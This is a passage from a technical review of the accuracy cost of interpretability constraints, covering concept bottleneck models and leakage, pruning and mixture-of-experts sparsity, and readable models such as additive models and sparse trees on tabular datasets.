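| Animals | 9 | 92.5% | 68.2% | 76.2% |

With the full lists, the strict bottleneck came within about a point of the ordinary network. With the short lists, it fell behind by 17 points on birds and 24 on animals. (The ordinary network doesn't use the concepts, yet its two scores on birds differ by almost four points, so small gaps in this table mean little.)

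The two losses seem to have different causes. On animals, a linear classifier given the true values of all nine concepts reaches only 76.2% accuracy, so most of the loss comes from what the list omits. On birds, the 22 true concepts give 84.9%, more than any of the networks achieved, so the main problem there must be mistakes in predicting the concepts. A long list probably makes such mistakes less harmful, since the other concepts can still point to the right species.

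Synthetic data can separate the two causes more cleanly. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, using a rule based on seven body parts. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A bottleneck with exactly the seven concepts in the rule reached 84.5%, because it couldn't recognise all of them. For example, it detected knees no better than chance. When the researchers corrected all its uncertain concept predictions, its accuracy rose to 92.0%.

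They also tried a list that annotators might plausibly write after seeing a limited sample of robots. It named the six specific types of foot in the sample instead of the general shape of the feet. Four other types appeared only in the test. This bottleneck got 77.6% of the robots right, or 85.7% after corrections. With every concept corrected, it got 92% right among robots with familiar feet and 77% among those with new ones. Corrections fix mistakes about the listed concepts but can't add a concept that isn't on the list.

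Skirzyński and colleagues' other task shows that a bottleneck can also improve performance. The models had to check handwritten Sudoku solutions, and the 27 concepts were whether each row, column and block contained every digit once. A solution is valid when all 27 are true, so the list is complete by definition. The models could decline to answer but had to be right 99% of the time when they answered. Under this requirement, the bottleneck could answer for 79.8% of the boards and the ordinary network for 2.6%.

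Skirzyński and colleagues suggest this is probably because the bottleneck learns each check separately, while the ordinary network has to learn the whole rule at once. Theory predicts this benefit for tasks that split into parts. The bottleneck also received 27 extra labels per board, so the comparison favours it. When the researchers lowered the image resolution, the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half, and the bottleneck could handle only 58.8% of them.

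### Choosing concepts to suit the task

If a fixed list of concepts may be incomplete, developers can let the task determine the list. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a frozen pretrained network and a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of unnamed features. An ordinary classifier, the teacher, learns the task from the network's output. In each round, the method finds the inputs on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher and adds a feature that helps explain the difference. People or software name the features only after selection ends.

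The bottleneck matched the teacher on most of the six image datasets, came within two points of it on dog breeds and skin lesions, and did better on flowers. On five of the six, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier with access to the whole dictionary. Harder tasks needed more concepts. Reaching 90% of the bottleneck's final accuracy took 27 concepts or fewer on three of the datasets, but 135 on skin lesions. On text, the bottleneck used about 94 concepts to sort news stories by topic with 90.4% accuracy, 0.2 points below its teacher, and 100 to match its teacher at classifying sentences from medical abstracts.

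The teacher used the same pretrained network as the bottleneck, so these comparisons don't measure the gap to a model trained from start to finish on the task. A weak teacher is also easy to match. In another experiment on the medical sentences, the bottleneck beat a weak teacher by 16 points but got only 43.8% right, while a linear classifier on the whole dictionary got 70.9%.

Features that suit the task may also be hard to name. For the text datasets, Stammer and colleagues had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict how active the feature would be in new documents. With the stronger teachers, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.47 for news and 0.53 for medicine. The selected features contain nearly all the information the task needs, but their names describe them only roughly. The features also have graded rather than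 yes-or-no values, and versions with discrete values usually needed more concepts to reach the same accuracy.

### Why leakage makes the loss look smaller

Graded scores allow leakage, in which a concept score carries information about the answer that isn't part of the concept. In the example of the four bird species, if wing colour is the only concept, the model could give the two red-winged species scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and the two blue-winged ones 0.3 and 0.1. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the exact score identifies the species, so the model gets every answer right, whereas a strict bottleneck could get only 50% right. Anyone who compared this model with an ordinary network would conclude that the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

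*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as $I(Y;\hat C\mid C)$, the information that the scores give about the answer beyond what the true concepts give. It is one bit in this example. Because the scores are a function of the input, this leakage can't exceed $I(Y;X\mid C)$, so it can at most restore what the list omits. Makonnen and colleagues estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, and comparing their log losses. On synthetic data with controlled leakage, the estimates mostly moved in the right direction, although a few were negative, which true leakage can't be.

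A complete list doesn't prevent every kind of leakage, because one concept's score can still carry information that belongs to another. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each concept separately, by how much more information its score carries about the answer than the true concept does. The paper also shows that ordinary accuracy figures can be badly misleading. Two models trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes had 100% accuracy on both the concepts and the answers. When the researchers replaced the scores with the true concept values, the first model still got every answer right, but the second model's accuracy fell to about 33%. The only difference in their training was the weight on the concept labels, which was ten times smaller for the second.

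Parisini and colleagues also compared complete and incomplete lists on five datasets. For classifiers trained on the true concepts alone, removing a large share of the concepts lowered accuracy from essentially 100% to between 65.5% and 84.0%. They then trained bottlenecks with graded scores on both lists, at three levels of concept supervision. Leakage was higher with the incomplete list in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

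Many developers make the final step, $\psi$, linear so that people can read it, but a weighted sum can't express a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present". When the rule was nonlinear and $\psi$ was linear, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons. Training seems to push whatever $\psi$ can't express into the concept scores.

These results suggest an easy way to predict the loss in performance before building the model. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several classifiers on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If only the linear one does badly, the problem is the form of $\psi$. If even flexible classifiers do badly, the list of concepts is incomplete, and the researchers conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model unless more concepts are available. The test doesn't measure whether a network can recognise the concepts in an image, and its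 reliability depends on the quality of the concept labels.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

The bird dataset CUB shows how much the labels matter. Its species-level labels, set by majority vote, mark a species' typical leg colour as present even in photographs where the legs are hidden. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these labels agree with annotators' judgements of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. The species-level labels identify every species, but the best classifier trained on the photograph-level labels was right 37.5% of the time. The reported accuracy of widely used concept models is more than 70%.

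The 37.5% figure isn't an upper limit, because a single annotator labelled each photograph and yes-or-no labels lose finer detail that a network can use. Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on, to find out where the rest of the accuracy comes from. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the species from the scores alone.

| Part of the photograph behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
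|---|---|---|
| Most or all of it | 95.8% | 72% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Limiting the scores to the largest patches removed 29 points of species accuracy but only about 5 points of concept accuracy. Most concepts describe one part of the bird, so a patch should often be enough to judge them. Much of the information about the species must therefore have come from elsewhere in the picture. Some of the loss is probably genuine, since a small patch can cut off a shape or pattern. Training the concepts and the species jointly with the largest patches raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

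Even when a model scores a concept on patches of the image, the highest-scoring patch can be in the wrong place. With species-level labels, that patch was near the correct part of the bird for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is a good clue to the species. With photograph-level labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. The gap of two to seven points that Koh and colleagues found on birds therefore probably understates what a model would lose if it could use only visible evidence for each concept. The labels are too noisy to show by how much.

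### Concept embeddings and residual channels

Developers who know that their concepts are incomplete can deliberately let more information through. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. From the image, it computes one vector for the concept's presence, $v_{\text{yes}}$, another for its absence, $v_{\text{no}}$, and a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The score sets how much of each goes into the mixture $v$:

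$$v = s\,v_{\text{yes}} + (1-s)\,v_{\text{no}}$$

The model computes its answer from these mixtures. If someone corrects the concept to "present", the mixture becomes $v_{\text{yes}}$. But both vectors depend on the image, so two birds with the same score for red wings can have different vectors, and the difference may reflect their beaks.

Embedding models recover nearly all the lost accuracy, but their concept scores no longer determine the answer. In Marcou and colleagues' experiments with short concept lists, embedding models equalled the ordinary network on birds, at 64.8%, and came within a point of it on animals, at 91.9%. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier tests on birds in which embedding models kept essentially the same accuracy after up to 90% of the concepts were removed. Saralajew and colleagues trained a classifier on an embedding model's scores and got 69.7% of species right,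 compared with 76.9% for the model itself. With photograph-level labels, the figures were 52.2% and 67.5%. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, but the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, so someone relying on the scores would have had almost no sign that the evidence was gone.

The extra information may also fail on unfamiliar inputs. With the incomplete list of robot parts, Skirzyński and colleagues' embedding model was 85.8% accurate before any corrections, 8 points higher than the standard bottleneck. But neither it nor two other designs that let extra information through beat the ordinary network, even after corrections. The embeddings contained the missing foot shape, since a classifier trained on robots with new foot types read it from them with 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on familiar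 types had between 30% and 90% accuracy on the new ones, so the model had no reliable way to use the information.

A residual channel leaves the concept scores $\hat c$ unchanged and adds unnamed numbers $r$ beside them, so the answer is $\psi(\hat c, r)$. The language model Steerling-8B has one. Unlike an embedding, a residual channel puts the unnamed information in a known place, so people can measure how much the model depends on it. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes switching the channel off and counting how often the prediction stays the same. With 10,000 independent test inputs, the measured share is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true value with at least 95% confidence. The measure doesn't detect leakage inside the concept scores.

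If the channel is large, the model's predictions may depend very little on its concepts. Marcou and colleagues added 20 unnamed numbers to their bottleneck and reached 68.2% on birds with the short list, 20 points more than the strict version. With 500 unnamed numbers and no further precautions, correcting the concepts barely changed the accuracy. They prevented this by adding a training penalty for wrong answers the model gives when its concept scores are replaced with the true values. With the penalty, corrections worked about as well with 500 numbers as with 20. Their model also learns how the concepts and the unnamed numbers vary together, so correcting a concept can adjust the related unnamed numbers. This lets people influence the channel through the concepts, but they still can't read what it contains.

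### Whether leakage is a defect

Espinosa Zarlenga, who introduced the general form of this penalty, argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as harmful. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. With an incomplete list, a model without leakage can't be accurate. He calls leakage benign if the unnamed part supplies the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in the part that changes when someone corrects that concept.

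He tested this on birds with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. The model with the unnamed numbers got 73.3% of species right, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and predicted the concepts almost equally well. It also used the concepts in a similar way. Of the five inputs with the largest weights in the final step for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, about as many as two independent bottlenecks that differed only in random seed (4.5). Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that the leaky model explains as much as the strict one and is far more accurate.

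The comparison supports his claim that leakage need not distort the use of the named concepts, but it doesn't make the explanation more complete. The extra 25.7 points of accuracy come from information outside the 22 concepts, so the named concepts can't account for the model's success on roughly a quarter of the photographs. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage is benign and regard the bird dataset's concepts as incomplete. They reply that researchers should find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

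There is also a problem with using a model's response to corrections as evidence that leakage is harmless. Parisini and colleagues report that embedding models with more leakage sometimes respond better to corrections. Training with corrections can teach a model to put extra information about the answer into whichever vector the correct value selects, and they found signs of this in two of their five datasets. This is less of a problem for Espinosa Zarlenga's model, whose unnamed numbers stay the same when someone corrects a concept.

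Leakage often does harm when developers haven't trained against it. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three robot concept lists that software had labelled or written. On the list with machine-made labels, correcting concepts to their true values lowered the standard bottleneck's accuracy by 14.7 points on average. They then rounded the model's scores to yes or no, which changes none of its stated concepts, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had been relying on the exact scores, which any correction erased.

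## Does sparsity hurt factual recall more than reasoning?

Sparsity limits how much of the network can work on an answer, unlike a concept bottleneck, which limits the information that can reach it. Whether sparsity hurts factual recall more than reasoning depends on whether it reduces the number of weights the network stores or the number it uses at a time. Networks with fewer weights tend to lose facts first. Networks that store many weights but use only a few at a time recall facts well but fall behind on mathematics and code.

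Most of the experiments behind this pattern were designed to make models smaller or faster, and few tested whether the models became easier to interpret, so they are only indirect evidence about transparency constraints.

### Three resources that sparsity can restrict

Pruning sets weights to zero, usually after training, which leaves fewer nonzero weights to store what the network has learned. Activation sparsity instead limits how many neurons are active at once, and expert sparsity does the same for the sub-networks, or experts, in a mixture-of-experts model.

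A model's total parameters are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses to process one token. In a dense model, which has no separate experts, the two numbers are the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which uses two of the eight experts in each layer, so only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active for each token.

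### Pruning removes facts first

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's memory for facts with its ability to use information in the prompt. For example, a model might have to name a novel's author from memory, or with the help of a passage that names the author. In a stricter version, the passage gave a made-up answer, so a model that relied on memory would get it wrong. Other prompts gave examples of an unfamiliar rule, which the model had to work out and apply.

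The researchers pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, without retraining them. The table shows how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| Task | Dataset | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Answer from memory | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Find the answer in a passage | TriviaQA, filtered | 50% |
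| Find the answer in a passage | Natural Questions | 60% |
| Find a made-up answer in a passage | DissentQA | 70% |
| Learn a linear rule from examples | Synthetic data | 60% |

Dense models that were smaller from the start showed the same pattern, so the loss of facts isn't just damage from the pruning procedure.

A likely reason is that unrelated facts are hard to compress. By the same counting argument that Adler and Shavit use, storing $n$ unrelated yes-or-no facts takes at least $n$ bits of parameters, whereas a rule takes the same space however many cases it covers. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) tested this idea on small language models trained on number sequences. As the weights were stored less precisely, recall of random sequences fell far faster than recall of sequences that followed a formula. Lower precision is a different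 constraint from sparsity, but both leave fewer bits for storage.

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, tested whether pruning does more harm on harder tasks. They varied difficulty in six ways, including the number of options in a multiple-choice question and the number of worked examples in the prompt. They could remove the smallest 10% to 15% of the weights with little harm on easier versions, but the harm grew steadily with difficulty. On an exam covering many subjects, removing 14% of a model's weights didn't lower its accuracy when the prompt included five worked examples, but did when it included none. Later training on a difficult task didn't undo the damage. However, they ranked questions without supporting text as the hardest in their question-answering test, so their measure of difficulty partly reflects recall.

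Work on newer models partly confirms the pattern. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) studied compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning, and found that pruning damages knowledge more than reasoning. According to *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), reasoning scores in larger models stay nearly flat until 50% to 60% of the weights are gone, while factual question answering drops abruptly. Newer, more efficient small models, such as Phi-3-mini, decline faster at first, so the safe sparsity levels from 2023 may be too high for them.

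Other results complicate the picture:

- *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that models with whole layers removed recovered up to 90% of their original performance on classification after further training, but much less on mathematics and code. One such model still had trouble with simple arithmetic after nearly 100 billion word fragments of further training. The comparison is with classification rather than recall, so it doesn't directly contradict Jin and colleagues.
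- Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, found that pruned models lost the specifics of a smart-home command before its general intent. Such a model might recognise a request to change the lighting but choose the wrong lamp. These details depend on the context the model receives, so pruning can also damage the use of information in the prompt.
- Low scores can exaggerate the loss of reasoning. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes pruned reasoning models that reach the correct answer but then repeat themselves and never commit to it. The test counts these responses as wrong.

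### Extra experts help recall more than reasoning

Results from mixture-of-experts models, however, seem to suggest that sparsity hurts reasoning more than recall. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, trained dense and mixture-of-experts models to memorise phone books with up to three million invented entries. The size of the largest phone book that a model could recall with over 90% accuracy depended on the model's total parameters. One mixture-of-experts model with only 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a network of 50 points, accuracy depended mainly on active parameters, and extra experts did little to improve it.

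They then trained some models on about 65 billion word fragments of general text and others on a similar amount of mathematics. The mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense models with the same total parameters on questions about world knowledge, but did worse on commonsense and mathematics questions.

Jelassi and colleagues' theory helps explain the difference. To memorise $n$ random examples, a model can divide them among $K$ experts, so each expert only has to store about $n/K$. For inputs of dimension $m$, the number of active parameters is then roughly

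$$\frac{n}{K} + Km$$

where the second term pays for choosing the expert. With a million examples, 100 dimensions and 100 experts, this comes to about 20,000 active parameters, compared with about a million for a dense model, leaving out constants and logarithms.

Experts don't help in the same way when the model has to combine information from across the input. Jelassi and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that must decide whether two points in a network share a neighbour. Attention passes information about the connections to the experts as a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. If the list is too short, it loses necessary information that no number of experts can recover. A model with 64 experts can be only about an eighth as wide as a dense model with the same total parameters. The proof covers a single layer, and a deeper model could spread the work over several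 steps.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* that adding experts can reduce reasoning performance. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion word fragments. When they added experts but kept the width and the number of active experts fixed, training loss kept falling and accuracy on TriviaQA kept rising. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell.

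They give two reasons. The first is active compute, the arithmetic a model does for each token (word fragment). Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts at a time did better on mathematics. The second is the amount of training text per parameter. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 tokens per total parameter, or a little over six billion parameters for their training set. In larger models, each expert sees too little text to learn a general method, although the extra parameters still help with facts.

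Performance on code followed a similar pattern. Neither reinforcement learning on mathematics problems nor taking the most common of 128 answers removed the decline on GSM8K. But when the compute budget was small, sparser models did better even on mathematics. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more training text could shift the best design towards greater sparsity.

Overfitting may contribute to the problem. Jelassi and colleagues found that, above a certain size, mixture-of-experts models had a larger gap than dense models between their accuracy on mathematics problems seen in training and their accuracy on new ones. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data.

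The division between memory and reasoning is also less clear than these results suggest. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, as a memorisation task, while Jelassi and colleagues group it with reasoning tasks.

### Why the results differ

Pruning and expert sparsity change different resources, as the table shows.

| Change | Total parameters | Active parameters | Factual recall | Reasoning |
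|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune a dense model | Fewer | Fewer | Fails early | Usually lasts longer |
| Replace a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model of equal total size | Same | Fewer | About the same | Worse |
| Add experts without using more at a time | More | About the same | Better | Levels off or gets worse |

Recall follows total parameters in all three rows. Reasoning follows active parameters more closely, which fits the theory in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026). Its upper bounds on error depend on active parameters much as they do in dense models, and only logarithmically on the total number of experts. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) also finds that performance falls when a model with more experts must do less computation to keep the same total size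 and ratio of active experts.

The number of active parameters can't fully explain why reasoning survives pruning, since pruning reduces it too. Removing scattered weights may preserve reasoning because it leaves the network's width and depth intact. This is consistent with the lasting damage to arithmetic from removing whole layers. But Jin and colleagues' smaller dense models could also still use the prompt, despite being narrower or shallower. Copying an answer from a passage or learning a simple rule probably takes much less computation than solving a mathematics problem, so the apparent contradiction comes partly from counting different tasks as reasoning.

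These results suggest that factual recall will suffer first under a transparency constraint that limits the number of nonzero weights, as in weight-sparse transformers trained for readable circuits. Making the network wide enough to keep the same number of nonzero weights should prevent much of that loss. The pruning experiments can't confirm this, because they removed weights from trained models instead of training wide, sparse ones from the start.

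### Keeping most neurons silent

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) tested activation sparsity by adding a small training penalty on neuron activity. The models had 0.5 to 2 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons in each wide layer. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the average number of active neurons per layer from 911 to 29, about 0.5% of the total. Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests fell from 46.4% to 46.2%. At the other sizes, average accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points in either direction, and the researchers found no significant difference on any test.

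The loss rose slightly, from 2.255 to 2.297 nats. On either of the curves used earlier to convert loss into compute, this is a factor of about 1.4 in compute, though those curves come from other models and data. The baseline used ReLU, which most current models have replaced with smoother activation functions. An ordinary model with one of these functions scored 47.1%, so the sparse model was 0.9 points behind the best unconstrained model. A stronger penalty lowered the sparse model's accuracy to 44.8%.

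None of the seven tests required models to recall facts without answer options, so the experiment can't show whether sparsity hurts recall more than reasoning. Some tests were also too hard for models of this size. On CommonsenseQA, both kinds of model scored close to the 20% that guessing would give.

One finding suggests that facts may need more active neurons. Words for specific places and substances, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated the most neurons, while fragments of web addresses activated the fewest. The penalty allowed this variation, and some positions activated over ten times the average number of neurons. A constraint that allowed the same small number at every position might therefore do more harm to recall.

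### Harder combinations need more experts

The best number of active experts may also depend on how many skills a task combines. In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models with eight experts per layer on symbolic puzzles that combined up to eight rules, then tested the models on new combinations. Models that used one expert at a time always did worst. Two active experts were enough for easy puzzles, but for puzzles with four or more rules, the best number roughly matched the number of rules.

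Zhao and colleagues explain this as a balance between two errors. With $N$ basic tasks, $k$ active experts out of $T$, and $m$ training examples, they model the total error as

$$\frac{N^2}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{Nk\,d_N}{m}\log\frac{T}{k}}$$

leaving out constants. The first term is the error from having too few experts to cover the $N^2$ pairs of tasks. The second is the error from learning with limited data, where $d_N$ measures the complexity of the part that chooses the experts. If we ignore the slowly changing logarithm, the total is smallest when $k$ is proportional to $N(m/d_N)^{1/3}$. The best number of active experts therefore rises with the number of tasks and, more slowly, with the amount of data.

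This derivation depends on the strong assumptions that every input combines exactly two tasks, all tasks are equally important, and the experts divide the combinations evenly. Zhao and colleagues also assume the form of the first term instead of proving it. Their puzzle experiment varied the number of rules in each problem, which isn't the same as $N$, so it supports the general idea more than the formula.

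Their second experiment is less convincing. The researchers asked Mixtral to write short texts that combined several language skills, and changed how many experts it used without retraining it. With its usual two experts, Mixtral scored perfectly on one or two skills and zero on four. With four experts, it earned full marks on four skills 20% of the time. But it did much worse on a single skill with three experts than with two. The error margins suggest that each setting was tested on only about five texts, and the published results for three and eight experts are identical, which may be a mistake.

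### Are experts easier to read?

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a mixture-of-experts model designed to be easier to interpret. It uses ReLU inside each expert, which keeps most neurons inactive, and sends each word fragment to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

The first test of MoE-X used models trained to predict moves in records of chess games, where the board position provides known features to look for. With equal active parameters, MoE-X had a loss of 0.211, compared with 0.213 for a dense model. Its neurons also matched facts about the board better, scoring 0.428 compared with the dense model's 0.356. Switch, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, scored 0.424, so most of this improvement didn't require MoE-X's special design. When the board was reconstructed from the neurons' activity,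 MoE-X scored 0.840, Switch 0.734 and the dense model 0.608.

On ordinary text, Yang and colleagues reported perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss in nats, so lower is better.

| Model | Active parameters | Perplexity on OpenWebText | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (dense) | 124 million | 22.83 | 44.36 |
| Switch, small | 180 million | 18.36 | 38.90 |
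| MoE-X, small | 180 million | 19.42 | 42.58 |
| GPT-2 Medium (dense) | 354 million | 17.19 | 35.70 |
| Switch, medium | 555 million | 15.43 | 34.71 |
| MoE-X, medium | 555 million | 14.78 | 35.16 |

MoE-X beat GPT-2, but it used about 50% more active parameters and stored many more in total. Compared with Switch, a fairer baseline, MoE-X was worse on both datasets at the small size and had mixed results at the medium size. The readable design therefore seems to perform slightly worse than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. The experiments didn't test factual recall or mathematics separately, so it isn't clear which would decline more.

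Ordinary mixture-of-experts models may already be more readable than dense ones. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, in 12 language models. A single neuron in an expert was often enough to identify a concept, while in dense models it usually took several. The difference was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time. It also held between OLMoE, which has about 7 billion total and 1 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 7 billion parameters. This supports Elhage and colleagues' prediction that mixture-of-experts models would contain less superposition.

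The method favours experts to some extent. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the words the model had sent to it, so the choice of expert had already partly sorted the words. They also reported the best expert for each concept, which doesn't show that every expert is readable.

If the trend holds, the best designs for readability and reasoning may differ. Using a smaller share of experts makes neurons more readable, but in Nakamura and colleagues' larger models it eventually lowered performance on mathematics and code. Factual recall kept improving as they added experts, so it did not conflict with readability.

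## Can properties of a dataset predict the cost on tabular data?

Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns. A hospital's records, for example, might have a row for each patient and columns for age, blood pressure and diagnosis. Tabular data allow the most direct test of whether task properties predict performance cost, because hundreds of tables are publicly available, many models train on them in seconds or minutes, and researchers can measure a table's properties before training anything.

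Dataset properties predict fairly well how hard a table is for readable models and which of those models will do best when the target is a number, but they predict little when it is a category. Attempts to predict how far readable models fall behind unconstrained ones have found only weak effects. Theory suggests that how strongly the inputs interact and how noisy the target is should both matter.

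### Additive models and sparse trees

A generalised additive model predicts with a sum of curves, one for each input:

$$f(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_k(x_k)$$

In a model of hospital readmission, a plot of the curve for age shows how much a patient's age adds to the predicted risk, whatever their blood pressure. Some versions also include a few pairwise terms, such as $g_{12}(x_1, x_2)$, which a reader can view as heat maps. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a popular version that builds its curves and pairwise terms from many small decision trees.

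A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the patient over 60?", with a prediction at the end of each path. A sparse tree has few enough questions to fit on a page. CART, the classic training method, picks the best question at each step without considering later questions. Newer methods, such as Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT), search for the tree with the best balance of accuracy and size.

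Additive models can be harder to interpret than they look. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (John, 2025) describes several ways the data can fail to determine the model's curves. For example, if everyone in a dataset started work at 20, a model could move part of the effect of age into the curve for work experience without changing any prediction.

### What a sum of curves misses

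An additive model assumes that no input changes the effect of another. A task's interaction order is the largest number of inputs whose joint effect can't be split into effects of fewer inputs. A sum has order one and a product of two inputs has order two. Interaction order differs from maximum arity because an additive model has no intermediate steps. A product of three inputs can be computed by multiplying two numbers at a time, so its maximum arity is two, but its interaction order is three.

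Suppose two independent inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there is no noise. If the target is $y = x_1 + x_2$, two straight lines fit it exactly. If it is $y = x_1x_2$, we can write each input as $x_i = \tfrac12 + u_i$ and get

$$y = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12u_1 + \tfrac12u_2 + u_1u_2$$

The first three terms are separate effects that an additive model can fit exactly, but no sum of curves can reproduce any of the last term. Since each $u_i$ has a variance of $1/12$, the separate effects together have a variance of $1/24$ and the last term has a variance of $1/144$. The best additive model therefore accounts for 6/7 of the variance in $y$, or 86%, however much data it learns from. This share, called $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the mean.

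If the inputs range from $-1$ to 1 instead, raising $x_1$ raises the product when $x_2$ is positive and lowers it when $x_2$ is negative. These effects cancel on average, so the additive model can do no better than predict the mean.

| Target | Range of inputs | Best $R^2$ with curves only | Best $R^2$ with curves and all pairwise terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 to 1 | 100% | 100% |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 to 1 | 86% | 100% |
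| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 0 to 1 | 73% | 97% |
| $x_1x_2$ | $-1$ to 1 | 0% | 100% |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | $-1$ to 1 | 0% | 0% |

Interaction order determines whether an additive model can fit the target exactly, while the size of the loss depends on how much of the variance comes from interactions. The loss also depends on the scale of the target. For example, if $y$ is the product of positive inputs, $\log y$ is the sum of their logarithms, so an additive model can predict $\log y$ perfectly.

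Large interactions seem to be less common in real tables than this example might suggest. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on datasets dominated by high-order interactions but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small.

### Sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well dataset properties predict the performance of readable models. The researchers used nine methods for regression (predicting a number) on 137 datasets and seven methods for classification (predicting one of two categories) on another 79. Some methods, including EBM, were used for both. They tuned each method separately for each dataset and kept the models small, with trees at most six questions deep.

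They also measured properties of each dataset, such as the number of rows and columns. For regression, they added three measures of the target: its strongest correlation with any single column, the error of a linear model, and the error from copying the target value of the most similar row. This last error is high when the target is noisy or changes abruptly, or when there are too few rows to find a close match. For classification, they measured how well the best single column separates the two categories and how often a row's nearest neighbours belong to the other category.

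They then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the methods' average score from these properties. Its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.64 for regression and 0.28 for classification. In regression, the three measures of the target were the most useful, and the numbers of rows and columns mattered little.

The figure of 0.64 is less impressive than it looks because the forest, in effect, predicted the methods' scores partly from quick trial runs of similar methods. It had to predict the average score of nine methods, including linear regression and a nearest-neighbour method, and two of its three best predictors were the errors of a linear model and a nearest-neighbour model. Such predictions are useful in practice, but they don't identify a property of the data that explains the difficulty.

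Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the difference in score between each pair of methods. In regression, this worked for most pairs, but not for very similar methods such as EBM and another additive model. Linear models fell behind when the relationship was far from linear. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did well on small datasets but less well on large ones. Tripling its search time on ten large datasets made almost no difference, and the researchers blame its penalty for long formulas. The forest's predictions were less accurate when the test data had a different range of target values from the training data.

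In classification, the forest could rarely predict the differences. EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the other methods had no stable order. Billa and colleagues suggest that classification depends on exactly where a model draws the boundary between categories, which general measures of a dataset don't capture. Prediction may also have been harder because there were fewer datasets and the methods differed less.

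The study includes only readable methods, so its results can predict which transparency constraint will reduce performance least on a given table, but not how much worse a readable model will do than an unconstrained one. If every readable model scores badly on a dataset, a neural network might also score badly or might do far better.

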